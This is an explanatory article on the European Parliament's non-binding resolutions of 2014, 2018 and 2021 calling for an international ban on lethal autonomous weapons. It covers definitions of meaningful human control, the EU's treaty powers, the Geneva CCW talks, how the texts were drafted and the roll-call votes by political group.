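# European Parliament resolutions calling for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons

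## What the Parliament can ask for and who decides

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The European Parliament, the directly elected assembly of the European Union, called for an international ban on them in a resolution of 12 September 2018. It repeated the call on 20 January 2021 in a wider resolution on artificial intelligence. Both resolutions were non-binding requests. The governments of the member states decide the EU's foreign and security policy, and the talks on a possible ban take place in Geneva under a UN convention whose parties act by consensus.

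### Weapons that choose their targets

There is no generally accepted definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) defines a LAWS as a weapon without meaningful human control over the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking a target. Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems* uses the military phrase "target selection and engagement" for these functions. Under the Parliament's definition, a machine that only takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not a LAWS.

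Meaningful human control requires real, informed power over the decision to attack. Roughly, a person has to know what the target is and what surrounds it, and have the time and means to call the attack off. *European parliament for killer robot ban*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, uses a simpler test, describing weapons that choose and attack a target "without human intervention". But an operator who has two seconds to approve whatever a screen proposes does intervene, and still controls very little. No treaty defines meaningful human control, and nobody has settled how much knowledge or time is enough.

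The pilot of a remotely piloted drone may sit thousands of kilometres away, but she watches a video feed, picks the target and fires the missile. The University of Pretoria's *UP Law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018) distinguishes armed drones, where a human being takes the decision from a distance, from autonomous weapons, where on-board computers take it.

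A missile-defence gun on a warship is harder to classify. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it carries out both critical functions, detecting and tracking an incoming missile and firing within seconds without anyone approving the individual shot. Governments that operate such guns tend not to count them as lethal autonomous weapons, because the crew decides when the gun is active and it shoots at a narrow class of fast-moving objects. The European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's large centre-right group, took this view in the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), tabled a week before the September vote. The motion exempted weapons built to defend against missiles, munitions and aircraft, but called for human operators to decide on any attack against an aircraft with people inside. Some politicians are uneasy about the exemption.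 In June 2018, Swiss members of parliament asked their government whether the air-defence systems it was considering buying could attack without a human confirming the target, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. If an operator picks the target through its camera, it is in effect a single-use drone. Other loitering munitions use software that compares what the sensors detect with a stored profile, such as that of a radar or a tank, and dive when the two match. The person who launches one knows the area and the type of target, but not which object it will hit, when it will hit, or who will be standing nearby. This is the kind of weapon the Parliament's definition most plainly covers. Even so, a defender of the weapon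 could reply that a small search area, a short flight and a working abort link together amount to meaningful control.

Whether a ban would cover that munition depends on how its terms are defined. Under the EPP's motion, a weapon would count as autonomous only if its makers had designed it to modify its own logic, disregard its original tasking and change its rules of engagement without human interaction. A loitering munition that follows its programme does none of these things. The motion also treated control as meaningful if the operator could change the task or end an engagement to comply with the laws of war, and an abort link might meet that test. Britain, then a member state, also had a definition that differed significantly from those of other countries, and according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, its Ministry of Defence said in June 2018 that it had no plans to change it.

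### Who makes the EU's foreign policy

The Treaty on European Union separates the common foreign and security policy from ordinary EU lawmaking. Under Article 24, national governments define the policy through the European Council, where heads of state and government meet, and the Council, where ministers meet. Both act unanimously unless the treaties provide otherwise. They cannot pass legislation in this field, and the EU's Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over it. The EU therefore could not outlaw autonomous weapons through a foreign-policy law, and it is hard to see how anyone could sue the Council for failing to seek a treaty.

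The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief and a vice-president of the European Commission, carries out what the governments have agreed. Under Article 27, the High Representative also presents the Union's agreed position in international organisations and at conferences. Where member states disagree, an EU statement has to stay general or leave the point out, and each government speaks for itself.

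Article 36 sets out the Parliament's role in foreign policy. The High Representative must regularly consult it on the main aspects and basic choices of that policy and ensure that its views receive due consideration. The Parliament may put questions and make recommendations to the Council and the High Representative. It can also adopt resolutions, either to close a debate or on the basis of an own-initiative report, which one of its committees drafts without a legislative proposal. None of these has legal force, and the Council can give a recommendation due consideration without acting on it.

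In its resolutions the Parliament asked above all for a "common position", a term that has two meanings. Until 2009 a common position was a specific legal instrument of EU foreign policy. The Lisbon Treaty abolished it. The history note in ONKI's *common position*, an entry in an online thesaurus of EU terms, records that Council decisions replaced it on 1 December 2009. The nearest equivalent now is a decision under Article 29, which sets the Union's approach to a particular region or theme. Member states must make their national policies conform to it and, under Article 34, uphold it in international organisations. Politicians also use the term more loosely, for any line that all the governments have accepted. An agreed statement at a UN meeting is a common position in this loose sense, but it does not bind national policy as an Article 29 decision does.

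A single government can block such a decision, but Article 31 also lets a state abstain and formally declare that it will not apply the decision, while accepting that it commits the Union. Szép and Wessel, in *Mapping the Current Legal Basis and Governance Structures of the EU’s CFSP*, call some of the treaty's rarely used provisions "sleeping beauties" and argue that willing governments could vote by qualified majority more often without changing the treaties. For example, under Article 22 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the European Council can unanimously identify a strategic interest, and the Council can then adopt follow-up decisions by majority. This would probably not help here, because Article 31 rules out majority voting on decisions with military or defence implications. A position on which weapons armies may use seems very likely to have such implications,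 although a lawyer could argue that arms control is diplomacy.

The Parliament has real power over spending, because under the ordinary legislative procedure (Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) a funding programme becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council both agree to its text. The Council of the European Union's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament* (2018) lists 47 acts from the session of 2 to 5 July 2018, 17 of them legislative. The first legislative act listed is the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, a fund for developing military equipment. That week the Parliament also adopted a recommendation on autonomous weapons, which the Council had no duty to follow.

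### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. It bans or restricts the use of particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The rules for these weapons are in separate protocols on subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join.

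The parties to the CCW take decisions by consensus, so a single objector can block a new protocol or weaken the mandate for negotiating it. They still managed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and campaigners against autonomous weapons cite this as a precedent. But governments that wanted full bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up on the CCW and wrote separate treaties, in 1997 and 2008, without several of the main military powers.

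The UN first took up autonomous weapons as a human rights question. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a law professor at Pretoria and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended that states halt work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules. Angela Kane, then the UN's senior disarmament official, recalls pressing governments to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where she felt it belonged. Sixteen countries spoke there in favour of taking it up under the CCW. The convention's parties agreed to do so in November 2013 and held informal meetings of experts in May 2014, 2015 and 2016.

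At the end of 2016 the states party to the convention set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met from 13 to 17 November 2017 and again from 9 to 13 April 2018. The discussion was still at an early stage. According to the group's report, United Nations (2018), the first agenda item after the general exchange of views was how to characterise the weapons. The report also lists the European Union among the participants, together with states, the Red Cross and campaign groups. The EU is not a party to the convention, so it can make statements but only the states take part in decisions by consensus.

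### The Parliament's earlier calls

The Parliament first asked for a ban on 27 February 2014, in a resolution condemning the use of armed drones for targeted killings outside the law. The European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014), which five political groups tabled, pointed to a steep rise in drone strikes abroad and an unknown number of civilian deaths. Its second paragraph made six requests to the High Representative, the member states and the Council, including a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that allow strikes "without human intervention".

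The European Parliament's *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014) called for a ban on developing autonomous weapons as well as using them, which was broader than the CCW's usual focus on use. Its test was narrower than the later one, because "human intervention" could mean a person pressing a button, and the motion did not mention meaningful control. The common position it sought concerned armed drones, not autonomous weapons. Members adopted the resolution by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions, but they were voting mainly on drones.

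Parliament made its next notable call on 5 July 2018, in its yearly advice to the Council before the UN General Assembly. Eugen Freund, an Austrian Social Democrat, drafted it for the foreign affairs committee, and European Parliament (2018) gives the text as the committee tabled it. One long point on armed robots and drones includes requests that the Council work towards a "ban on weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force" and "urgently develop and adopt a common position on autonomous weapon systems" before the relevant UN meetings. The common position was now to cover autonomous weapons themselves. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots names the European Council as the addressee, but the recommendation went to the Council of ministers.

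The result was 390 in favour and 103 against, with 110 abstentions. (The Parliament's own web summary, the European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council on the 73rd Session* (2018), misprints the last figure as 10.) A count of the names in the European Parliament's *Minutes of proceedings* (2018) gives this breakdown by political group:

| Group in 2018 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
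| EPP (centre-right) | 114 | 25 | 24 |
| S&D (social democrats) | 163 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR (conservatives) | 0 | 9 | 47 |
| ALDE (liberals) | 57 | 0 | 4 |
| GUE/NGL (left) | 3 | 7 | 29 |
| Greens/EFA | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| EFDD (Eurosceptics) | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| ENF (far right) | 0 | 27 | 5 |
| No group | 2 | 15 | 1 |

By January 2021, ALDE had become Renew Europe, the ENF had been succeeded by Identity and Democracy, the EFDD had dissolved, and the British members had left with Brexit.

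The table is poor evidence of what members thought about autonomous weapons, because the recommendation covered many other subjects. Members held separate roll-call votes on parts of the passages about Security Council reform, Western Sahara and access to abortion, but not on the point about armed robots. Most members of the left group abstained in July, although the group had co-signed the 2014 call for a ban and would co-sponsor the resolution of September 2018. Gilles Lebreton, the French ENF member who later drafted the 2021 report, voted against the whole text, but that doesn't show whether he opposed the point about armed robots.

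The expert group's next session in Geneva opened on 27 August 2018, less than eight weeks after the vote. In September the Parliament was still asking for a common position.

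## The resolution of September 2018

Unlike the recommendation of July, the resolution of 12 September 2018 dealt only with autonomous weapons. It began as an initiative of the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of green and regionalist parties. According to Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018), a press release from the day before the vote, the group wanted a common EU position, a treaty banning the weapons, and a guarantee that the European Defence Fund would not pay for them. Greens/EFA had pressed the other groups for months to agree to a debate. Parltrack, a website that archives the Parliament's records, logged a change of dates from 3 and 4 July to 11 and 12 September, so the debate and vote seem to have been postponed until after the summer. By then the expert group in Geneva had finished its August session, and the next chance to influence governments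 there was the annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November.

Members tabled seven motions. Six political groups (the EPP, S&D, ALDE, Greens/EFA, GUE/NGL and EFDD) then signed a joint motion, which replaced their separate ones under the Parliament's rules. It kept the number of the Greens' motion. The European Parliament's English summary and Agence Europe list these six groups, while the Parliament's French summary, *Résolution sur les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2018), adds the conservative ECR. The ECR probably tabled the seventh motion and then declined to sign the joint one, which would fit with most of its members abstaining in the vote.

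### What the groups agreed

*Ontwerpresolutie over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018), the Dutch version of the Greens' motion, called for an international ban. The EPP's motion, tabled the same day, contained no such call.

| | Greens/EFA motion | EPP motion | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | Those that select and attack targets without meaningful human intervention | Only those designed to change their own logic, disregard their tasking and change their rules of engagement | Those without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
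| Common position | Before November 2018 | Yes, with no deadline | Before November 2018 |
| International ban | Yes | No | Yes, through negotiations on a binding instrument |
| Stages to prevent | Research, development and production | None | Development and production |
| EU defence money | Repeat the Parliament's position of March 2018 | No demand | Repeat the Parliament's position of March 2018 |
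| Defensive systems | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |

The adopted text fills three pages of the EU's Official Journal, according to the contents list in *Amtsblatt C 433 der Europäischen Union* (2019). The scope of the definition in its preamble depends heavily on the word "individual". The person who launches a loitering munition with a stored target profile does not choose the individual target, so the munition is a LAWS unless it is under some other form of meaningful control. The EPP's definition would have excluded it. An army is unlikely to order a weapon designed to disregard its tasking, so a ban based on the EPP's definition would have prohibited almost nothing.

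The EPP did get some of its limits into the preamble, which excludes automated, remotely operated and teleoperated systems from the definition of LAWS, although engineers and lawyers disagree about where an automated weapon ends and an autonomous one begins. The EPP had also wanted to state that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist, but the joint text instead refers to an unknown number of countries and companies that are reportedly developing them. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament calls for killer robot ban* (2018) reprints a press release that quotes the range members had in mind, from "missiles capable of selective targeting" to learning machines that decide "whom, when and where to fight". The lower end of that range arguably includes missiles that a crew fires into an area and that then pick out a vehicle by its radar profile,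 which were not new in 2018.

The first substantive request is for a common position. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) quotes the requirement that this position ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions, "including during deployment". This phrase, which follows the Greens' motion, excludes the view that careful design is enough. The Dutch government held roughly that view at the time, regarding good programming before deployment as sufficient. The EPP had wanted the EU to begin with a preliminary working definition of both LAWS and meaningful human control and had set no date, whereas the joint text gave 28 governments about ten weeks to adopt a common position.

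Members then urged the High Representative, the member states and the Council to work towards international negotiations on a "legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). The Greens' motion had asked them to work for an international ban. The adopted wording is more exact, since a political declaration would not satisfy it, but it asks governments only to work towards starting talks. It also does not specify whether the talks should be held under the CCW, where one state can block them, or elsewhere.

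The next passage stresses the importance of preventing the development and production of weapons that lack human control over target selection and engagement. Bütikofer and colleagues had wanted to prevent research as well. Leaving research out made the demand easier to accept, because researchers who train software to recognise vehicles in aerial images may not know whether it will be used in a weapon or a traffic survey. By the development stage, somebody is usually building a particular product, but the text does not explain where research ends.

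The Parliament recalled its March position on the European Defence Industrial Development Programme and said it was willing to take a similar one on the larger European Defence Fund planned for after 2020. The Greens' motion cited in particular Article 6 of the programme's rules, which sets out what the EU may pay for. Defence funding was the only one of its demands that the Parliament could pursue with its own powers. The European Parliament's online summary wrongly dates the earlier position to 13 March 2013. The Greens' and the EPP's motions both give the correct year, 2018.

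The joint text took its exemption for defensive systems from the EPP's motion, along with a condition about aircraft with people inside. The motion, as it appears in the European Parliament's records, exempts weapons "specifically designed to defend own platforms, forces and populations" against fast-changing threats such as missiles. The joint text also states that EU forces operate no LAWS, but it drops the EPP's assurance that their allies operate none either.

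This clause fits awkwardly with the definition because it exempts weapons for their purpose, whatever the degree of human control. Without it, a warship's missile-defence gun on its automatic setting might well be a LAWS. There is a practical case for exempting such a gun, since an incoming missile can leave a crew only seconds to respond and shooting it down usually kills nobody. But almost any army can describe its weapons as defensive, and "such as" leaves the list of threats open. A sentry gun that fires at people crossing a border would be a harder case. Its makers could say it defends the population, although a person on foot is hardly the kind of threat the clause describes.

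The Greens obtained nearly all their demands, and the EPP protected the weapons European armies already had. The EPP gave up its definition and its warning about Europe's technological edge, which may have been easier because the resolution was not binding.

### Rivals and civilian research

Members debated the subject on 11 September with Federica Mogherini, then the High Representative. They had also debated it in November 2016.

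The main objection to a strict line was that Europe's rivals would not keep to it. The EPP had warned in its motion that with "too many self-imposed restrictions", Europe risked losing its technological edge, and possibly advantages on the battlefield, if other major powers did not intend to accept similar rules. The worry is reasonable, because a weapon that reacts in milliseconds may beat one that waits for a person, and an army that has renounced the faster weapon can't acquire it quickly.

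Supporters replied that an arms race would itself make Europe less safe. In the Greens' motion, Bütikofer and colleagues argued that autonomous weapons could greatly speed up fighting and set off an unprecedented arms race, and that the EU would gain influence by acting together. They also cited the 2017 open letter in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies warned of wars fought faster than people can comprehend. In its press release, the Parliament called for a ban "before it is too late", presumably because governments find it easier to renounce a weapon they have not yet bought.

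The EPP warned about restrictions that Europe imposes on itself, whereas the resolution asked for an international treaty that would also bind Europe's rivals. If China, Russia and the United States joined and inspectors could check their compliance, the EPP's objection would be much weaker. But autonomy depends largely on software, and an inspector would probably struggle to tell whether a drone's operator has to approve each attack. A treaty without the major powers, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, would leave Europe with the self-imposed restrictions that the EPP feared. The objection already applied to the demand on defence money, which limited only what the EU itself paid for.

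Another concern was that rules on weapons would hold back civilian AI. EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service, records that Mogherini raised it herself. The resolution responds indirectly through the documents it cites, which include an open letter of July 2015 signed by over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, the founders' letter of 2017, and a pledge by 240 technology organisations and 3,089 individuals never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons. The Greens' motion had cited the two letters but not the pledge. CHAI's *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), from a research centre on AI safety, noted that the resolution had cited the centre and others concerned with AI risk.

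The signatures are decent evidence that many people who build AI did not expect a ban to harm their work. The signatories are not a representative sample, though, because those who disagreed had no reason to sign. The definition is probably more reassuring, because it covers weapons and not the software techniques inside them. A company could still sell image recognition under such a ban, but might have to find out how its customers intended to use it.

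Supporters also made arguments that would hold even if Europe had no rivals. According to the press release, members stressed that "machines cannot make human-like decisions" and that humans remain accountable for decisions over life and death. The EPP's motion also made the point about accountability, which helps explain how the groups could agree on a text. The resolution adds that badly written code, or a cyberattack by an enemy state or a non-state group, could make a weapon malfunction. This is a weaker argument for banning autonomy in particular, because hackers can also attack a remotely piloted drone, although its pilot may notice that something is wrong.

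### The vote

Members adopted the resolution by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The votes in favour made up 82.5% of those cast, or 92% without the abstentions, and represented about 75% of all 751 seats. Conn reports that 82% of the members voted in favour, which is the share of those who took part. Turnout was 83 members higher than in July, probably because the Parliament also voted that day on a copyright directive and on whether to open proceedings against Hungary over the rule of law.

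A count of the names in the European Parliament's *Result of roll-call votes* (2018) gives this breakdown:

| Group in 2018 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 198 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D (social democrats) | 174 | 1 | 0 |
| ECR (conservatives) | 9 | 0 | 61 |
| ALDE (liberals) | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| GUE/NGL (left) | 44 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| EFDD (Eurosceptics) | 17 | 16 | 3 |
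| ENF (far right) | 13 | 20 | 1 |
| No group | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The three abstainers on the left, all from Ireland's Sinn Féin, later recorded that they had meant to vote in favour. Such corrections do not change the official result.

No EPP member voted against the joint text or abstained, although the group had not called for a ban in its own motion. The vote is better evidence of opinion on autonomous weapons than the one in July, because members were voting on nothing else. But they took only one roll-call vote, on the whole resolution, so the record doesn't show whether an EPP member who voted for it was enthusiastic about a treaty or had doubts about one but cared about the exemption for missile defence.

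The roll call does not record why ECR members abstained. The group's two largest parties, the British Conservatives and Poland's Law and Justice, were wary of giving the EU a bigger role in defence, and may have disliked the common position more than the idea of human control.

The split among the Eurosceptics and the far right followed national party lines. In the EFDD, 13 of the 17 votes in favour came from Italy's Five Star Movement, and 14 of the 16 votes against came from British members, most of them elected for the UK Independence Party. Only about half of the group therefore supported the joint motion that carried the EFDD's name. In the ENF, all the French and Dutch members who took part voted against, while the Italians and Austrians voted in favour. The French members who voted against included Gilles Lebreton, who later drafted the Parliament's next text on the subject.

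### How campaigners received it

Campaigners used the vote to press national governments. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, urged the member states to "start negotiating a new ban treaty without delay". PAX called the vote "an important signal". Its 2019 report *Crunch Time*, written for the next round of talks, cited the 82% majority alongside a 2017 call for a ban by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted its government to follow the Parliament's lead by backing a treaty and passing a national law against the weapons.

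The governments that campaigners had to persuade disagreed widely. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots compared several of their positions that month. Austria, together with Brazil and Chile, wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on human control. France and Germany proposed a political declaration without legal force, which Germany saw as a step towards new law and France as the end of the process. Ireland thought it premature to negotiate a treaty. Italy believed that existing rules could deal with the concerns and wanted to examine the possible benefits of greater autonomy. The Netherlands did not support new law. In Belgium, members of the national parliament had already called for a ban treaty, and the Campaign complained that their government had ignored them.

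## The resolution of January 2021

The Parliament returned to autonomous weapons on 20 January 2021, in a much broader resolution on artificial intelligence that began as an own-initiative report by the Legal Affairs Committee. About half of its 96 paragraphs come under a heading on international law and military uses, and the rest cover areas such as hospitals, courts, transport, facial recognition and cross-border lawsuits. Wahl (2021), in *EP Input on AI*, summarises the principle behind all of them as the requirement that AI remain a tool that helps people make decisions.

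Gilles Lebreton, by then a member of the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID) group, drafted the report. *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes his statement after the vote that the report covered "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health". In his explanatory statement, printed in the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), he writes that any legal limits on military AI should respect the powers of states and the UN. He also writes that the 2018 resolution had already pointed out how dangerous LAWS are, but doesn't mention that he voted against that resolution or why.

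### How the committees wrote the text

Lebreton's draft of July 2020 defined LAWS by what they can do. Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Marcos ROS SEMPERE related to 2020/2013(INI)* (2020), a list of changes proposed by the social democrats' negotiator, preserves the draft's definition of LAWS as weapons "capable of identifying a target and deciding to attack it without human intervention". On this definition, a weapon is still a LAWS when an operator supervises it. Lebreton could therefore write, without contradiction, that LAWS were lawful only if a human could take over command at any time. His draft also called for a ban on systems without any human control.

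Ros Sempere proposed replacing this definition with the one from 2018, which defines LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control. He also proposed an EU-wide strategy against the weapons and a ban on "killer robots". All three changes are in the final text. But he kept a version of Lebreton's next paragraph, under which LAWS "can be authorized" if they are under strict human control. His amendments thus contained the same contradiction as the final resolution.

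The committee did not take up all his proposals. It kept two paragraphs he wanted to delete, one on the cases in which armies may use LAWS and another requiring LAWS to comply with the CCW. He had more success with the passage on the European Defence Fund. The draft had said that the fund existed to finance innovative military research, even when it concerned LAWS. The final text instead welcomes the agreement between the Parliament and the Council to keep weapons without meaningful human control out of the fund.

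The Foreign Affairs Committee contributed much of the rest. It adopted its opinion, drafted by the Estonian liberal Urmas Paet, on 6 July 2020, about a week before the date of Lebreton's draft. The vote was 60 to 6, with 4 abstentions. Reinhard Bütikofer, whose name came first on the Greens' 2018 motion, voted in favour. Four of the six votes against came from the left group, and all four abstentions came from ID.

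The 67 amendments to Paet's draft that Parltrack records varied widely in ambition. One would have asked Russia and the United States, as the main developers of LAWS, to stop designing, prototyping and producing them. Paet's committee addressed that request to developers in general, and the Legal Affairs Committee then left it out. Another amendment asked the members of the UN Security Council to classify armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but the opinion kept only a general passage about non-proliferation. Mick Wallace, an Irish member of the left group, wanted the UN to ban military applications of AI outright, according to Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2013(INI)* (2020). He later voted against the opinion.

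The Civil Liberties Committee made the plainest reference to a ban, in an opinion drafted by the Polish conservative Patryk Jaki. It recalled the Parliament's position in favour of banning the development, production and use of LAWS, and regretted that no worldwide convention dealt explicitly with them. The Legal Affairs Committee copied both points into paragraph 32.

The copying left some passages unclear. In paragraph 7, Parliament asks AI researchers to build "this principle" into military systems, but the preceding paragraph is about the EU taking a coherent line in international debates. In the Foreign Affairs opinion, "this principle" referred to compliance with the laws of war. Paragraph 30 requires military AI to tell apart combatants, non-combatants and "combatants on the battlefield", a confused distinction already in one of Ros Sempere's amendments.

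The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report on 10 December 2020 by 16 votes to 4. All seven EPP members present voted for it, as did the ID and ECR members, while the liberals and the Greens each split. The negotiators for the Greens and the left group, Sergey Lagodinsky and Emmanuel Maurel, voted against. Five social democrats attended, including Ros Sempere, but none is listed as voting for or against, and the committee recorded no abstentions. They appear to have declined to vote on a text their own negotiator had helped write. The report does not give their reasons.

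### What the resolution asks for

Much of the resolution's text on a ban restates earlier positions. In paragraph 27, members recalled that the Parliament had asked for a common position and for negotiations to prohibit LAWS, and they repeated the 2018 definition. Paragraph 29 adds a new demand for an EU strategy against LAWS and a ban on "killer robots", but it doesn't define that phrase or specify whether the ban should be a treaty.

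The new instruction to the High Representative, in paragraph 49, is weaker than the one from 2018, when members asked for negotiations on a binding instrument that would prohibit LAWS. This time they asked the High Representative to help advance work on a binding instrument "focused" (*axé*) on definitions, on the ethical and legal questions of human control, and on how closely people and machines must interact. Such a treaty could include a prohibition, but it could also contain only rules on training operators. The wording came almost unchanged from Paet's committee, which was probably following the agenda of the expert group in Geneva.

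Members asked twice for a common position guaranteeing meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, "including during deployment", but set no deadline. They also left out the 2018 exemption for systems that defend against missiles. In paragraph 20, they asked the High Representative to open the way to worldwide negotiations on controlling AI-enabled arms, and asked that the EU's arms export rules cover such weapons.

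Other paragraphs set conditions for military AI in general. Under paragraph 30, it must be able to recognise when a fighter surrenders, and must not have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering. Under paragraph 31, it must not be able to take autonomous decisions involving distinction, proportionality and precaution, the main rules on whom an army may attack and how. The two paragraphs are in tension, because AI that avoids indiscriminate effects has to tell soldiers from civilians, which is what distinction requires. They are compatible if the software only advises, for instance by marking a figure on a screen as probably surrendering, and a person decides what to do.

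Paragraph 1 of the resolution adds a second test of autonomy by reserving the word "autonomous" for AI systems that are not limited to their predetermined instructions. A loitering munition that follows a stored target profile arguably fails this test, as it would have failed the EPP's 2018 test, but it could still be a LAWS under paragraph 27. The definition in paragraph 27 varies by language. The French text has the 2018 phrase about selecting and attacking individual targets, but the Bulgarian text, the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021), omits "individual", the word that did most to bring such munitions within the 2018 definition.

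### The "last resort" clause

Paragraph 34 says that LAWS "should be used only as a last resort" and are lawful only under strict human control, with a human able to take over command at any time. The July draft already contained the condition about control, and the committee added the words about last resort before its December vote. The committee's press statement on the day of the vote, quoted in Janes' *No human out of the loop for autonomous weapons*, repeated the clause without the word "strict".

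The 2018 definition, which the resolution repeats seven paragraphs earlier, excludes weapons under strict human control, so the clause, taken literally, permits nothing. Yet the Parliament still regulated LAWS as if armies would own them. Paragraph 37 would confine their use to specific cases, under authorisation procedures that a state publishes or at least shows to its parliament. Paragraph 39 suggests adding them to the weapons covered by the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, and paragraph 40 asks for a ban on making them look human.

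The most likely explanation is that the resolution uses "LAWS" in two senses. The paragraphs that regulate use come from Lebreton's draft and make sense under his definition, which covers any weapon able to attack without human intervention. The paragraphs that call for a ban use the 2018 meaning. On this reading, the Parliament wanted to prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control and to restrict weapons that could operate that way but have someone in charge of them. Other phrases also fit this explanation. For example, members wrote of denying EU money to "LAWS without meaningful human control", a qualification that would be redundant if all LAWS lacked such control. However, the resolution gives only one definition of the term.

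One could also argue that paragraph 27 is about whether a person controls the selection and attack of individual targets, while paragraph 34 is about whether a person can take over at any time. A loitering munition with an abort link might lack the first kind of control but have the second, and so be both a LAWS and lawful. This reading removes the contradiction, but it would allow the weapon that the 2018 definition most plainly covers. It also conflicts with the rest of paragraph 27, under which human operators must always make the decision to select a target. A government that wanted to keep such munitions could still quote paragraph 34 in its defence.

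Alternatively, the clause might ban LAWS indirectly, by setting a condition that none of them can meet, but then regulating their use or trade would be pointless. Or the clause might describe current law, while the ban is what the Parliament wanted the law to become. Paragraph 32 gives this reading some support, because members regretted there that no convention existed. However, nothing in the text presents the clause as a temporary rule, and the existing laws of war do not generally require armies to use a lawful weapon only as a last resort.

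The rest of paragraph 34 is much clearer. It says that meaningful human intervention is essential in lethal decisions and that systems wholly outside human control and oversight must be banned without exception.

### The votes in January

Members could not easily rewrite the report at this stage, and the one amendment they voted on, to a paragraph about mass surveillance and social scoring, failed by 454 votes to 223. They could, however, ask for separate votes on single paragraphs and for split votes on parts of them. The European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021) gives the following figures for the passages on military AI:

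| Passage | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 34 without the "last resort" clause | 664 | 8 | 19 |
| The "last resort" clause | 360 | 314 | 19 |
| Paragraph 28: states should discuss and agree on autonomous weapons in the CCW | 396 | 257 | 39 |
| Paragraph 28: the EU can help member states harmonise their approach to military AI | 571 | 71 | 51 |
| Paragraph 33: the arms race is outpacing common rules | 396 | 274 | 23 |
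| Paragraph 37: use only in specific, authorised cases | 362 | 301 | 30 |
| Paragraph 50: a mechanism to enforce non-proliferation | 417 | 215 | 61 |
| Whole resolution | 364 | 274 | 52 |

The resolution as a whole received 52.8% of the votes cast, compared with 82.5% in 2018. Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* called the 2021 adoption "overwhelming", which is hard to reconcile with that share. The narrower result does not by itself show that support for a ban had weakened.

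The best evidence is the vote on paragraph 34. Without the "last resort" clause, that paragraph was a demand to ban weapons outside any human control. Only eight members opposed it, and 664 voted for it, 98 more than had voted for the whole 2018 resolution. The comparison isn't exact, because this ban is narrower than the one in the 2018 text. It would not cover weapons under some human control, even if that control was not meaningful. Members were also voting on only part of a paragraph, and that part did not mention a treaty.

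The Parliament would have deleted the clause if 24 of the clause's supporters had voted against it. The 314 opponents may have objected to the contradiction or to the idea of any lawful use of LAWS. In either case, their votes do not indicate opposition to a ban, because the clause appears to permit these weapons. Paragraph 37, which also treats LAWS as weapons that armies will use, met almost as much resistance.

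The objections to paragraph 33 are harder to interpret. The paragraph says that secrecy, and each state's interest in having the fastest and most effective offensive weapons, let the arms race get ahead of the law. A campaigner could read that as a reason to agree a ban quickly, and a sceptic as a reason not to pursue one. Paragraph 50 is similarly ambiguous, because non-proliferation usually means stopping more states from acquiring a weapon that some already have, as with nuclear arms.

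Some of the 257 members who voted against the first part of paragraph 28 may have lost confidence in the Geneva talks, but others may have objected to different statements in the passage, such as the one that the EU had only recently agreed to discuss AI in defence. Nobody asked for a separate vote on paragraph 49, which also calls the Geneva expert group the relevant forum for negotiations.

Members also had reasons for rejecting the resolution that had nothing to do with weapons. They split 345 to 323 over whether the Commission should only study a moratorium on facial recognition before considering one. A member who wanted a firmer line on facial recognition could have voted against the whole report while agreeing with all of its text on LAWS. In the same session, the annual report on the EU's foreign policy passed by 340 votes to 100, with 245 abstentions, so fewer members voted for it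 than for Lebreton's report.

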